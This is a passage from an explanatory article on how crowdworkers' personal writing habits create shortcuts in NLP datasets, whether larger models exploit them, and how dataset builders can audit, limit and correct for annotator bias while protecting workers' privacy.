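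A writer's habit differs from a giveaway word because the training data may contain no counterexample to it. Anyone who uses "nobody" in an entailed hypothesis provides a counterexample to the rule that "nobody" means contradiction, but only A's own sentences can contradict a rule about how A writes. In the earlier example of two writers who use "never" in opposite ways, B's sentences contradict the rule that "never" means contradiction, but not the rule that it means contradiction when A uses it. A model that can distinguish the two writers can learn a separate rule for each and fit the training data better than with any single rule. If A always answers a request for a false caption with the same stock sentence, the training set contains no counterexample to the rule that A's use of that sentence means contradiction.

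The ability to learn from rare cases could even make larger models more likely to pick up a writer's style, since one person's work is also a small part of the data. The average MNLI writer produced 0.26% of the pairs, more than twice the share that contradicts the overlap rule. If a larger model can learn from a few hundred scattered exceptions to overlap, it can probably also learn the habits of someone who wrote a thousand hypotheses. Bandel and colleagues' explanation for why larger models rely less on lexical cues would then predict that they rely more on personal ones.

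That prediction is far from certain. A writer's habits help a model only on examples it can't answer from the meaning, and a larger model has fewer of those. Bandel and colleagues warn against extending their findings to other cues.

### Shortcuts in prompts

Some results point the other way even for single words. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, studied in-context learning, in which a model sees a few solved examples in its prompt and no training takes place. The experiment worked as follows:

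1. They wrote prompts with four solved examples, such as film reviews labeled positive or negative.
2. They picked one label and added a trigger to the end of every example that had it. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut."
3. They added the same trigger to test items that had a different label, and measured how far accuracy fell below its ordinary level.

The table covers four sizes of OPT, a family of language models. Each figure is an average of the reported results for three sets of reviews and one set of offensive posts.

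| Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Drop with word | Drop with sentence | Accuracy left with word | Accuracy left with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points | 75.3% | 54.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points | 77.3% | 51.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points | 77.4% | 57.3% |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points | 71.1% | 57.1% |

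Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models exploit shortcuts more. With a trigger word, the evidence for this comes entirely from the largest model, because the other three show no trend. With a trigger sentence, the drop in accuracy hardly changed with size, and the largest model was still among the most accurate. In a separate comparison of two sizes of GPT-2, the trigger word lowered accuracy by an average of 1.0 points in the smaller model and 33.7 in the larger. But the smaller model was already close to chance on these two-way tasks, so it had little accuracy to lose.

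Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, reviewed this literature and also concluded that larger models are more prone to shortcuts. They suggest that larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from the examples in a prompt, including misleading ones.

This explanation can reconcile the prompt experiments with the results on overlap. In the prompts, the trigger always came with the same label, so a model that followed it was drawing a reasonable conclusion from very little evidence. MNLI, however, contains a few hundred pairs that show that overlap is unreliable. In both cases, the larger models may have learned more from their examples. A crowdworker's stock phrase is like the trigger in the prompts because nothing in the training data contradicts it.

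### Words and styles in the same data

To compare a word with a style fairly, both should predict the label equally well. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this by adding cues to existing datasets. In one version of a set of Yelp reviews, they inserted "honestly" into none of the one-star reviews, 25% of the two-star reviews, and so on up to 100% of the five-star reviews. In another version, a language model rewrote every review, using Shakespeare's style at the same rates as "honestly" and Hemingway's for the rest. A further version used formal and casual English.

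The ordinary test set followed the same pattern as the training set, while in a reversed test set the cue appeared most often in one-star reviews. If all five ratings are equally common, a model that used only the cue would get 40% right on the ordinary test and 0% on the reversed one.

Zhou and colleagues did the same with comments that express one of four emotional states. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy, averaged over five runs.

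| Cue | Yelp, ordinary | Yelp, reversed | Gap | Emotions, ordinary | Emotions, reversed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 63.4% | 36.4% | 27.0 | 91.4% | 20.3% | 71.2 |
| One of 15 synonyms | 63.5% | 44.8% | 18.7 | 91.0% | 50.2% | 40.8 |
| Formal or casual | 60.8% | 41.5% | 19.3 | 89.1% | 30.2% | 58.8 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 60.4% | 33.3% | 27.1 | 73.7% | 18.7% | 55.0 |

On the reviews, BERT relied on the writer's style as much as on the giveaway word. On the emotions, it relied more on the word, but both gaps were very large. A model therefore doesn't need to be large to use style as a cue, at least when the style is this obvious. One rewritten beer review begins "Hark! A brew of wondrous balance", and words like "hark" and "thine" are themselves giveaway words. Two crowdworkers who write plain modern English would be much harder to tell apart.

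Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They concluded that larger models aren't necessarily more robust and that no model resisted every kind of cue. Their design comes closest to answering the question about size because it measures reliance on words and on styles in the same units. But BERT and Llama differ in much more than size, and the study draws its conclusion about robustness in general, not about whether style matters more relative to words as models grow.

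More recent work has found that chat models rely on styles that nobody planted. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that current models depend on links between sentence structure and subject area, although it calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because their training data isn't public. Murray and colleagues could check this for Tülu 3 because its training data is public. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, 85% of them in a single collection of coding problems. When questions about language used elaborate vocabulary, the finished model sometimes answered with computer code.

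They also gave 1,500 reasoning questions the layout of another part of the training data, with headings such as "Context:", without changing the questions themselves. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2, a model from another developer, hardly changed. Because only the style changed, the drop in accuracy is evidence that Tülu 3 relies on style as well as recognizing it. However, this test used the style of a whole dataset, which is usually easier to spot than one person's.

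### Recognition improves with better models

The evidence on recognition is more consistent. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which chatbot wrote a reply, and repeated the test with five pretrained models of different ages.

| Pretrained model | Five chatbots | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 90.8% | 69.8% |
| BERT | 91.1% | 66.0% |
| T5 | 90.5% | 67.9% |
| GPT-2 | 92.1% | 80.2% |
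| LLM2vec | 97.1% | 87.3% |

LLM2vec, the newest, is a method for turning a large language model into a text classifier. Compared with BERT, it made about two thirds fewer errors on the chatbots and almost two thirds fewer on the base models, which haven't been trained as assistants and are harder to tell apart by style. The improvement can't be attributed to size alone, since the five models also differ in design and training text.

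Ko and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen2.5, differing only in size, to identify which of five model families wrote a text. They used 10,000 training texts from each family.

| Parameters | Familiar topics and versions | New topics | New versions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 98.3% | 88.2% | 78.3% | 65.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 99.0% | 96.2% | 81.0% | 70.3% |
| 3 billion | 99.4% | 94.6% | 82.2% | 71.2% |
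| 7 billion | 99.6% | 97.6% | 82.8% | 72.1% |

Most of the improvement came between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Ko and colleagues point out that size helped more when the conditions changed, but accuracy under familiar conditions was already close to its maximum. The largest model made about 80% fewer errors than the smallest on both familiar texts and new topics, but only 20% fewer on new versions, whose style had changed. When topics and versions were both new, going from 1,000 training texts per family to about 30,000 raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 7.1 points, the same gain as going from the smallest model to the largest.

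### The Federalist Papers

A study of human authors found no such benefit from larger models. The *Federalist Papers* are 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym in 1787 and 1788. Jeong and Rockova (2025), in *From Small to Large Language Models*, used the 51 essays by Hamilton and the 14 by Madison whose authorship is settled. They had several language models convert each essay to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. They then trained a simple classifier on 64 essays, used it to predict the author of the remaining one, and repeated this for every essay. The loss is the average squared error,

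(1/65) Σ<sub>i</sub> (*p<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*)²,

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted probability that Madison wrote essay *i*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if he did and 0 if Hamilton did. They used two classifiers, the lasso, which keeps only the most useful numbers in the embedding, and a combination of decision trees.

| What the classifier saw | Loss, lasso | Loss, trees |
|---|---|---|
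| Word counts | 0.113 | 0.110 |
| Word counts condensed to ten numbers | 0.022 | 0.058 |
| BERT embedding | 0.128 | 0.135 |
| RoBERTa embedding | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4 embedding | 0.174 | 0.154 |
| Llama 2 embedding | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| Llama 3 embedding | 0.174 | 0.156 |

GPT-4 and the two Llama models did worse than BERT and RoBERTa, except that Llama 2 narrowly beat RoBERTa with the decision trees. Simple word counts beat all five. A classifier that ignored the text and always predicted Madison's share of the other 64 essays would have a loss of 0.174. Judged against that baseline, the lasso learned practically nothing about the author from the GPT-4 and Llama embeddings.

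Jeong and Rockova attribute this to the kind of words that distinguish Hamilton's writing from Madison's, such as "upon" and "on", or "while" and "whilst". The words in each pair mean the same thing, so a model that represents words by meaning places them close together. In Word2Vec, an older model, "while" and "whilst" are nearly as similar as "king" and "queen".

The study has little bearing on what a larger model could learn with training. The models in the table were frozen, and there were only 65 essays to learn from, 14 of them by Madison. When Jeong and Rockova fine-tuned BERT on sentences from the essays, it separated the known essays perfectly but could not clearly attribute the 12 disputed ones, a sign that it had memorized its training examples. By contrast, Sun and colleagues and Ko and colleagues trained the models on thousands of texts from each source.

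The amount of text per writer varies widely in crowdsourced datasets. The top MNLI writer produced almost 39,000 hypotheses, plenty for a large model to learn from, while some OpenBookQA writers produced only nine questions. Larger models probably recognize prolific writers better than smaller models do, but it is unclear whether they have any advantage with people who wrote very little.

### Does better recognition lead to more reliance?

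The evidence is indirect. On TVQA, stronger models answered more questions without the video, but they could have used facts about the shows or cues that all writers share. On Adversarial NLI, the gap between the full test set and the exclusive writers' examples was 3 to 5 points for each of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. These models differ mainly in how they were pretrained, so the similar gaps suggest that better pretraining neither removed the problem nor made it much worse, but they aren't evidence about the effect of size.

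Two comparisons of model sizes within a family are also inconclusive. The larger version of T5 relied less than the base version on wording that crowdworkers had copied from their instructions, but many writers shared that wording, so it doesn't reflect individual style. The gain from including the labeler's identity showed no consistent change between base and large models, but labelers leave no style in the text, so this comparison doesn't test style recognition either.

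Larger models seem to recognize writers better when they have enough training text, and they rely less on word overlap after fine-tuning on NLI. It is unknown whether they rely more on an individual's style.

### An experiment that could decide it

A direct test would take one model family at four or more sizes, such as the versions of Qwen2.5 that Ko and colleagues used, and fine-tune all of them on the same dataset with known writers. For every size, the researchers would measure five things:

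1. **Recognition.** They train the model to name the writer, and test it on premises or facts that don't occur in the training set, so that shared content can't reveal who wrote an example.
2. **ID gain.** They add the writer's identifier to each example, then repeat the training with identifiers shuffled between examples. The difference in accuracy between the two is the part of the gain that comes from the writer.
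3. **The writer gap.** They test two models on the same questions by the same person. One model has trained on that person's other examples, and the other has trained on an equal number by other people.
4. **Recovery.** They move some of the unseen writer's examples into the training set, as Geva and colleagues did. As a control, they add the same number by other new writers.
5. **Reliance on giveaway words.** They compare accuracy on examples where a word points to the right label with accuracy where it points to the wrong one.

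In the last measurement, examples with misleading words may be harder for other reasons. Planting cues would avoid this problem. For instance, researchers could insert "frankly" into 80% of everyone's contradictions and 20% of their entailments, then insert "honestly" at the same rates for half of the writers and at the reverse rates for the other half. "Frankly" would be an ordinary giveaway word, while "honestly" would help only a model that can tell which half the writer belongs to. Both words are equally informative once the writer is known, so researchers could directly compare how much a model relies on each.

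Bandel and colleagues found that BERT-base relied less on word overlap after six passes through the training data than BERT-large did after one, so the experiment should compare models after each pass, with a learning rate tuned for each size. Large models may also answer nearly everything correctly, which would leave no room for a gap in accuracy. Repeating the experiment without the premise or the question would prevent this, because the models would have only artifacts to use.

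The test also needs enough questions. Some groups of minor writers in OpenBookQA contributed as few as 44 questions, but the writers outside the top five wrote about 2,560 in total. If the researchers held out each of these writers in turn, and the two models in the third measurement disagreed on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the writer gap would be √(0.2 / 2,560), or 0.9 percentage points. They could then detect a difference of about 2.5 points between two model sizes.

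| What happens as models get larger | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Recognition and the writer gap grow, and reliance on giveaway words falls | Larger models pick up style more readily than giveaway words |
| Recognition improves, but the writer gap stays the same or shrinks | Larger models can recognize writers but don't rely on this more |
| The writer gap and reliance on giveaway words both grow | Larger models use cues of every kind more |
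| The writer gap and reliance on giveaway words both shrink | Larger models depend more on meaning |
| The writer gap grows, but other new writers' examples close it equally well | The model needed more varied examples, not that person's style |

The table omits the ID gain because a small gain is ambiguous, as in the earlier example of two writers. The writer gap can help interpret a small gain. If the gap is large, the model probably recognized the writers without help. If the gap is also small, the writers' habits probably made little difference to its answers.

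## How can dataset builders detect and limit the effect?

A dataset builder who knows who wrote each example can check for annotator bias with the tests Geva and colleagues ran in 2019. A few changes to those tests make it easier to separate the effects of a writer's habits from those of example difficulty and chance.

### An audit in five steps

Suppose that 50 people have written 10,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The audit goes as follows:

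1. The builder records the writer of every question, along with the fact or passage behind it and the version of the instructions the writer saw.
2. The builder plots each writer's share. Here, the five most productive people wrote 1,200, 900, 750, 650 and 500 questions, or 40% of the total, and the other 45 wrote about 133 each.
3. A model learns to name the writer from the text, and the builder tests it on facts that don't occur in its training data. Naming the top writer every time would give an F1 of 0.21 for that person, so a score of 0.6 would mean that the text contains clear clues.
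4. The builder divides the writers into ten groups of five, holds out each group in turn, and trains on the other 45 people's questions. The builder then does the same with ten random parts of the same sizes. Each question gets one answer from a model that has never seen its writer's work and one from a model that has. In both cases, the builder removes training questions that share a fact with a test question, keeps the training sets equal in size, and trains each model five times.
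5. For writers with a large gap, the builder sets aside half of the person's questions as a fixed test and moves some of the other half into training, to see whether accuracy recovers. As a control, the builder adds the same number of questions by other new writers.

The fourth step takes 100 training runs, but the first two take almost no work and can catch the worst cases. In CoS-E, a set of written explanations for CommonsenseQA answers, the incorrect explanation "rivers flow trough valleys" appears 529 times. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of such datasets, says it probably came from a single annotator.

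### When is a gap real?

Suppose that accuracy in the fourth step is 70% with the writer's other questions in training and 67% without them. Whether this 3-point gap is more than chance depends mainly on how much it varies between writers. If the gaps for individual writers have a standard deviation of *σ*, and writer *w* wrote a share *q<sub>w</sub>* of the questions, the standard error of the overall gap is about

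*σ* √(Σ<sub>w</sub> *q<sub>w</sub>*²).

Because a few people wrote so much, these 50 writers give about as much information as 23 who wrote equal amounts. If *σ* is 6 points, the standard error is 1.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 0.6 to 5.4 points. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

| Comparison | Standard error | Smallest gap it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
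| One test set by five writers against one random test set, 1,000 questions each | 4.1 points | 8 points |
| All 50 writers held out in turn, same questions in both conditions | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |
| The same, but wrongly treating all 10,000 questions as independent | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |

The first row assumes that question difficulty varies between writers with a standard deviation of 8 points. This is realistic, since the figure was about 13 points among the ten held-out TVQA writers that Yang and colleagues tested, or 7 without the one outlier. The last row assumes that the two models disagree on 15% of the questions. That row is far too optimistic for predicting results with new writers, because each person's questions reflect the same writing habits.

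More training runs reduce only the error that comes from training. In the 2019 experiments, the difference between the two kinds of split had a standard deviation across runs of 5.5 to 10.8 points for the small groups in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but at most 0.9 for MNLI. Several runs are therefore essential for small datasets.

The fifth step is noisier because it tests one writer at a time. With 450 test questions by the second most productive writer, the builder could detect a recovery of about 4 points. With 66 questions by a typical minor writer, the recovery would have to be nearly 10 points to be detectable, so the builder has to test minor writers together.

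### What a writer-disjoint test set costs

Two members of the 2019 team followed their own advice when they helped build StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021, *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*). Twenty-three people wrote the training questions, and six others wrote the 490 test questions.

If the six writers' questions vary in difficulty as much as those in the example above, a model's score of 64% has a standard error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.2 points if hundreds of people had written the same number of questions. The larger error matters less for ranking two models on the same test, since both answer questions by the same six writers.

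Having more people write the test questions makes the test score more precise. For a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error is 3.9 points with five writers and 2.2 with 25. A builder could keep all the training data by recruiting 25 new writers after the training set is finished and having each write 40 test questions. But the new writers would have less practice than the people who wrote the training set, so a low score might partly reflect confusing questions.

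Builders can also publish two test sets, one by writers who appear in the training set and one by new writers. *BullingerDB* (2026), a collection of handwriting from the letters of the Swiss reformer Heinrich Bullinger and his correspondents, does this for programs that transcribe handwriting. One test set has unseen letters by 144 frequent writers whose other letters are in the training set, and the other has letters by 652 writers with none in the training set. This design is worth copying, but with the new writers chosen at random. All of the new writers in BullingerDB are infrequent writers, so a gap in accuracy between the test sets could reflect differences between the two groups other than whether the program was trained on their handwriting.

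ROPES and Adversarial NLI keep some writers for testing only, but nobody seems to have counted how many other datasets do. Splitting the data so that no writer appears in both the training and test sets doesn't address habits that all writers share.

### Caps and varied instructions

Capping how much each person writes leaves a model less of any one style to learn. In the invented dataset, a cap of 200 questions per person would remove 3,000 questions by the top five writers, and replacing those questions would take about 23 more people at the average output. No one would then have written more than 2% of the questions, and the standard error of the gap would fall from 1.2 to 0.7 points. However, the builders would have to find, screen and train almost 50% more people.

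Stricter caps are possible when the work needs little training. *Coco-Nut* (2023), a Japanese dataset of voice descriptions, assigned ten recordings to each of 1,318 workers and paid them 200 yen each. But limiting how fast people work does little to limit each person's share of the dataset. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (2022) allowed each person one batch of 200 image captions per day, partly for diversity, but only 24 people took part. StrategyQA capped each writer's contribution and recruited new people throughout, yet it had only 29 writers, about a third as many as OpenBookQA.

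Dataset builders can keep quality up with unpracticed writers by having a trained group check the text. *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning* (2024) opened the writing to a broad pool of workers and had three people from a trained group of 38 check each result. The trained group's phrasing stays out of the dataset as long as its members only judge the text. *Teach Me to Explain* recommends having people edit the collected text, which can remove a writer's quirks, but a few editors who rewrite everything could replace those quirks with their own.

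Varied instructions address habits that writers copy from the examples they see. The StrategyQA team gave writers only a term from Wikipedia, such as "silk", and the answer the question should have, so there was little to copy. They used 1,799 terms and allowed at most five questions on each. The most common three-word sequence appears in roughly 1% of StrategyQA's questions, compared with 9.2% for HotpotQA, an earlier dataset of multi-step questions. StrategyQA's questions are also shorter and were filtered, so the terms may not explain the whole difference.

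Each new version of the instructions needs its own trial, and some will produce worse questions. Builders should also rotate the versions among writers. If each person sees only one version, a phrase copied from it will look like a personal habit in the audit.

### Monitoring during collection

Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *DQI* that fixing a dataset after collection wastes the money spent on the biased examples. They propose showing writers how each new example affects the dataset's quality, measured by seven properties of the text, such as its vocabulary and how often word sequences occur with each label. None of the seven takes account of who wrote the example, so the index would miss personal habits that cancel out across writers.

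Yang and colleagues suggest training a model as questions come in, so that writers can see whether it guesses their answers without the video. The StrategyQA team used a stricter version. Five fixed models tried each new question, and the software rejected it if at least four answered correctly. The software also rejected any question that three other models all answered correctly. The team retrained those three after every 1,000 questions to catch new patterns.

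The filter rejected 3,305 questions and kept 2,835. Many of the rejected questions may have been fine, because eight models guessing independently on yes-or-no questions would trigger a rejection 29% of the time. The filter also selects questions that particular models got wrong, which makes related models look worse on them.

Monitoring each writer wastes less work than monitoring single questions. After someone has written 100 four-option questions, a model that sees only the options should get about 25 right, give or take 4, if the options don't give away the answers. A score of 40 would be a good reason to review that person's work before they write 1,000 more.

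The next step depends on the cause. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They recommend retraining or filtering annotators who ignore instructions, but rewriting the instructions if those are unclear. They also object to managers refusing to pay large numbers of annotators when disagreement is widespread, because this is unfair and doesn't fix an unclear task. The same applies to writers who copy a phrase from the instructions, since they have done nothing wrong.

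### How often do papers report who did the work?

Readers can't judge any of this unless papers describe how the work was divided. For their review, Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract such details from papers describing 2,667 annotation tasks.

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of items | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| Number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% |
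| Items per annotator | 16.4% | 25.2% |

Papers now report the number of annotators fairly often, but they still omit it for a third of recent tasks. The last row, items per annotator, is unreliable because the model's answers agreed with the human reference answers at only 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two people reading the same papers did no better. Only about 11% of the tasks involved writing or rewriting text, so the table mostly describes labelers.

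Even full reporting of these details would not show whether one writer produced much of the dataset. None of the review's 26 categories covers how unevenly people shared the work, or whether the same people produced the training and test data. Dataset builders could report each of these two facts in a sentence.

### Correcting the model instead of the data

Researchers who have to use an existing dataset can try to keep the model from learning its artifacts. In the method called product of experts, they first train a biased model on partial input, such as the hypothesis without the premise. They then train the main model on the full input, but combine the two models' probabilities for each label. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) gives the rule as

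*p̂<sub>i</sub>* = *p<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub>* / Σ<sub>j</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>b<sub>j</sub>*,

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the main model's probability for label *i* and *b<sub>i</sub>* is the biased model's. Training raises *p̂* for the right label by adjusting only the main model, and the researchers discard the biased model afterwards.

Suppose the main model gives each of the three labels a probability of one third, while the biased model, based on the word "nobody", gives contradiction 0.90 and the others 0.05 each. The combined probabilities are then 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The training update to the main model's score for the right label is proportional to 1 − *p̂*, where *p̂* is that label's combined probability. This is 0.10 if the right label is contradiction and 0.95 if it is entailment, compared with 0.67 in either case without the biased model. The main model therefore learns little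 from examples that the artifact is enough to classify correctly, and much more from counterexamples.

The mathematical justification assumes that the artifact and the rest of the example are independent once the label is known. That is doubtful for "nobody", which is both an artifact and part of the sentence's meaning. *Guide the Learner* (2023) adds that the biased model can also get unbiased examples right, so the method can suppress useful ones.

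Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, tested a variant on SNLI with a 14-million-parameter model. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, a difference of about 20 test pairs, which could easily be chance. To measure reliance on artifacts, Mathew counted how often the main model gave the same label as a hypothesis-only model. This agreement fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

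The drop is bigger than it looks because even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model 45.8% of the time, which is how often the hypothesis-only model was right. A model with 89% accuracy whose mistakes were unrelated to the artifacts would agree about 44% of the time. Relative to that baseline, the excess agreement fell from about 6 points to 1. The paper also gives the hypothesis-only accuracy as 57.7%, but that figure can't be for the same model on the same test, because agreement would then have to be at least 46.8%.

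There are reasons for caution, however. Mathew didn't multiply the probabilities, but gave each example the weight

1 / (*c*<sup>1.5</sup> + *ε*),

where *c* is the biased model's highest probability for any label and *ε* is a small constant. This also reduces the weight of examples on which the biased model is confident and wrong, which are the counterexamples that a true product emphasizes. The published weights don't fit the formula either. They differ by a factor of ten between confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, where the formula gives a factor of less than four. The study is therefore weak evidence for product of experts as such.

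### A biased model that knows the writer

The same method could target personal habits if the biased model received the writer's identifier together with the hypothesis, or with the answer options in a multiple-choice dataset. The identifier alone wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't predict the answer in datasets like MNLI. With both inputs, the biased model could learn what a word like "never" indicates for each writer, and the main model would gain little from learning the same thing.

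The biased model's predictions must come from examples it didn't train on. Otherwise, it will have memorized the answers and will assign high confidence to all of them. It also needs enough text from each person to learn their habits. It would miss the habits of someone who wrote only nine questions, but the main model could hardly learn those either. The main model can still be used on text from new writers, because the biased model is needed only during training. The audit's fourth step would show whether the correction had worked, because the gap between familiar and new writers should shrink.

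No one seems to have published such a model. Mathew mentions the tendencies of specific annotators only as future work. The closest existing method is *BLIND* (2022), which trains a detector to predict a demographic attribute, such as gender, from the main model's internal representation of a text. The main model's training then gives less weight to examples on which the detector succeeds. A version that detected writers would be easy to build, but it would reduce the weight of examples whose writers it recognized, even if their style didn't help predict the answer. The most prolific writers' examples would lose the most weight.

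### Can builders release identifiers without exposing workers?

Every part of the audit needs worker identifiers, but workers may reasonably object to their identifiers being released. A marketplace typically gives each worker one permanent identifier, so anyone who has it can link that person's work across datasets, including surveys about health or politics.

Builders can replace each annotator's ID with a random code used only in one dataset, which prevents the ID from linking annotators across datasets without affecting the audit. They can also avoid collecting identities at all. *A Dataset for Interactive Vision-Language Navigation with Unknown Command Feasibility* (2022) did this by using anonymized logins for the 34 people who worked on it.

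A code doesn't make a writer fully anonymous, because text often contains enough clues to identify its author, or at least the author's age and gender (Li, Baldwin and Cohn, 2018, *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*). The sentences in a public dataset are available either way, but a code groups each person's sentences, making them easier to match with that person's other writing. The risk is small for someone who wrote 20 short questions and larger for someone who wrote thousands.

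Builders who consider this too risky can release less.

| What the builder releases | What other researchers can test | What it reveals about writers |
|---|---|---|
| A random code for each writer | Everything in the audit | Which sentences have the same author |
| A group number shared by five writers | The gap between familiar and new writers | Which sentences come from the same five people |
| One writer-disjoint split | Accuracy on new writers | Almost nothing |
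| Only the results of tests run on request | Whatever the builder agrees to run | Almost nothing |

Group numbers are a good compromise for most datasets, since they allow ten writer-disjoint splits in the invented example. They protect prolific writers less well, because the person with 1,200 questions would have written about 69% of their group's questions. This is another reason to cap how many questions each person writes. None of these options requires the writers' age, gender or nationality, and leaving them out makes the writers harder to identify.
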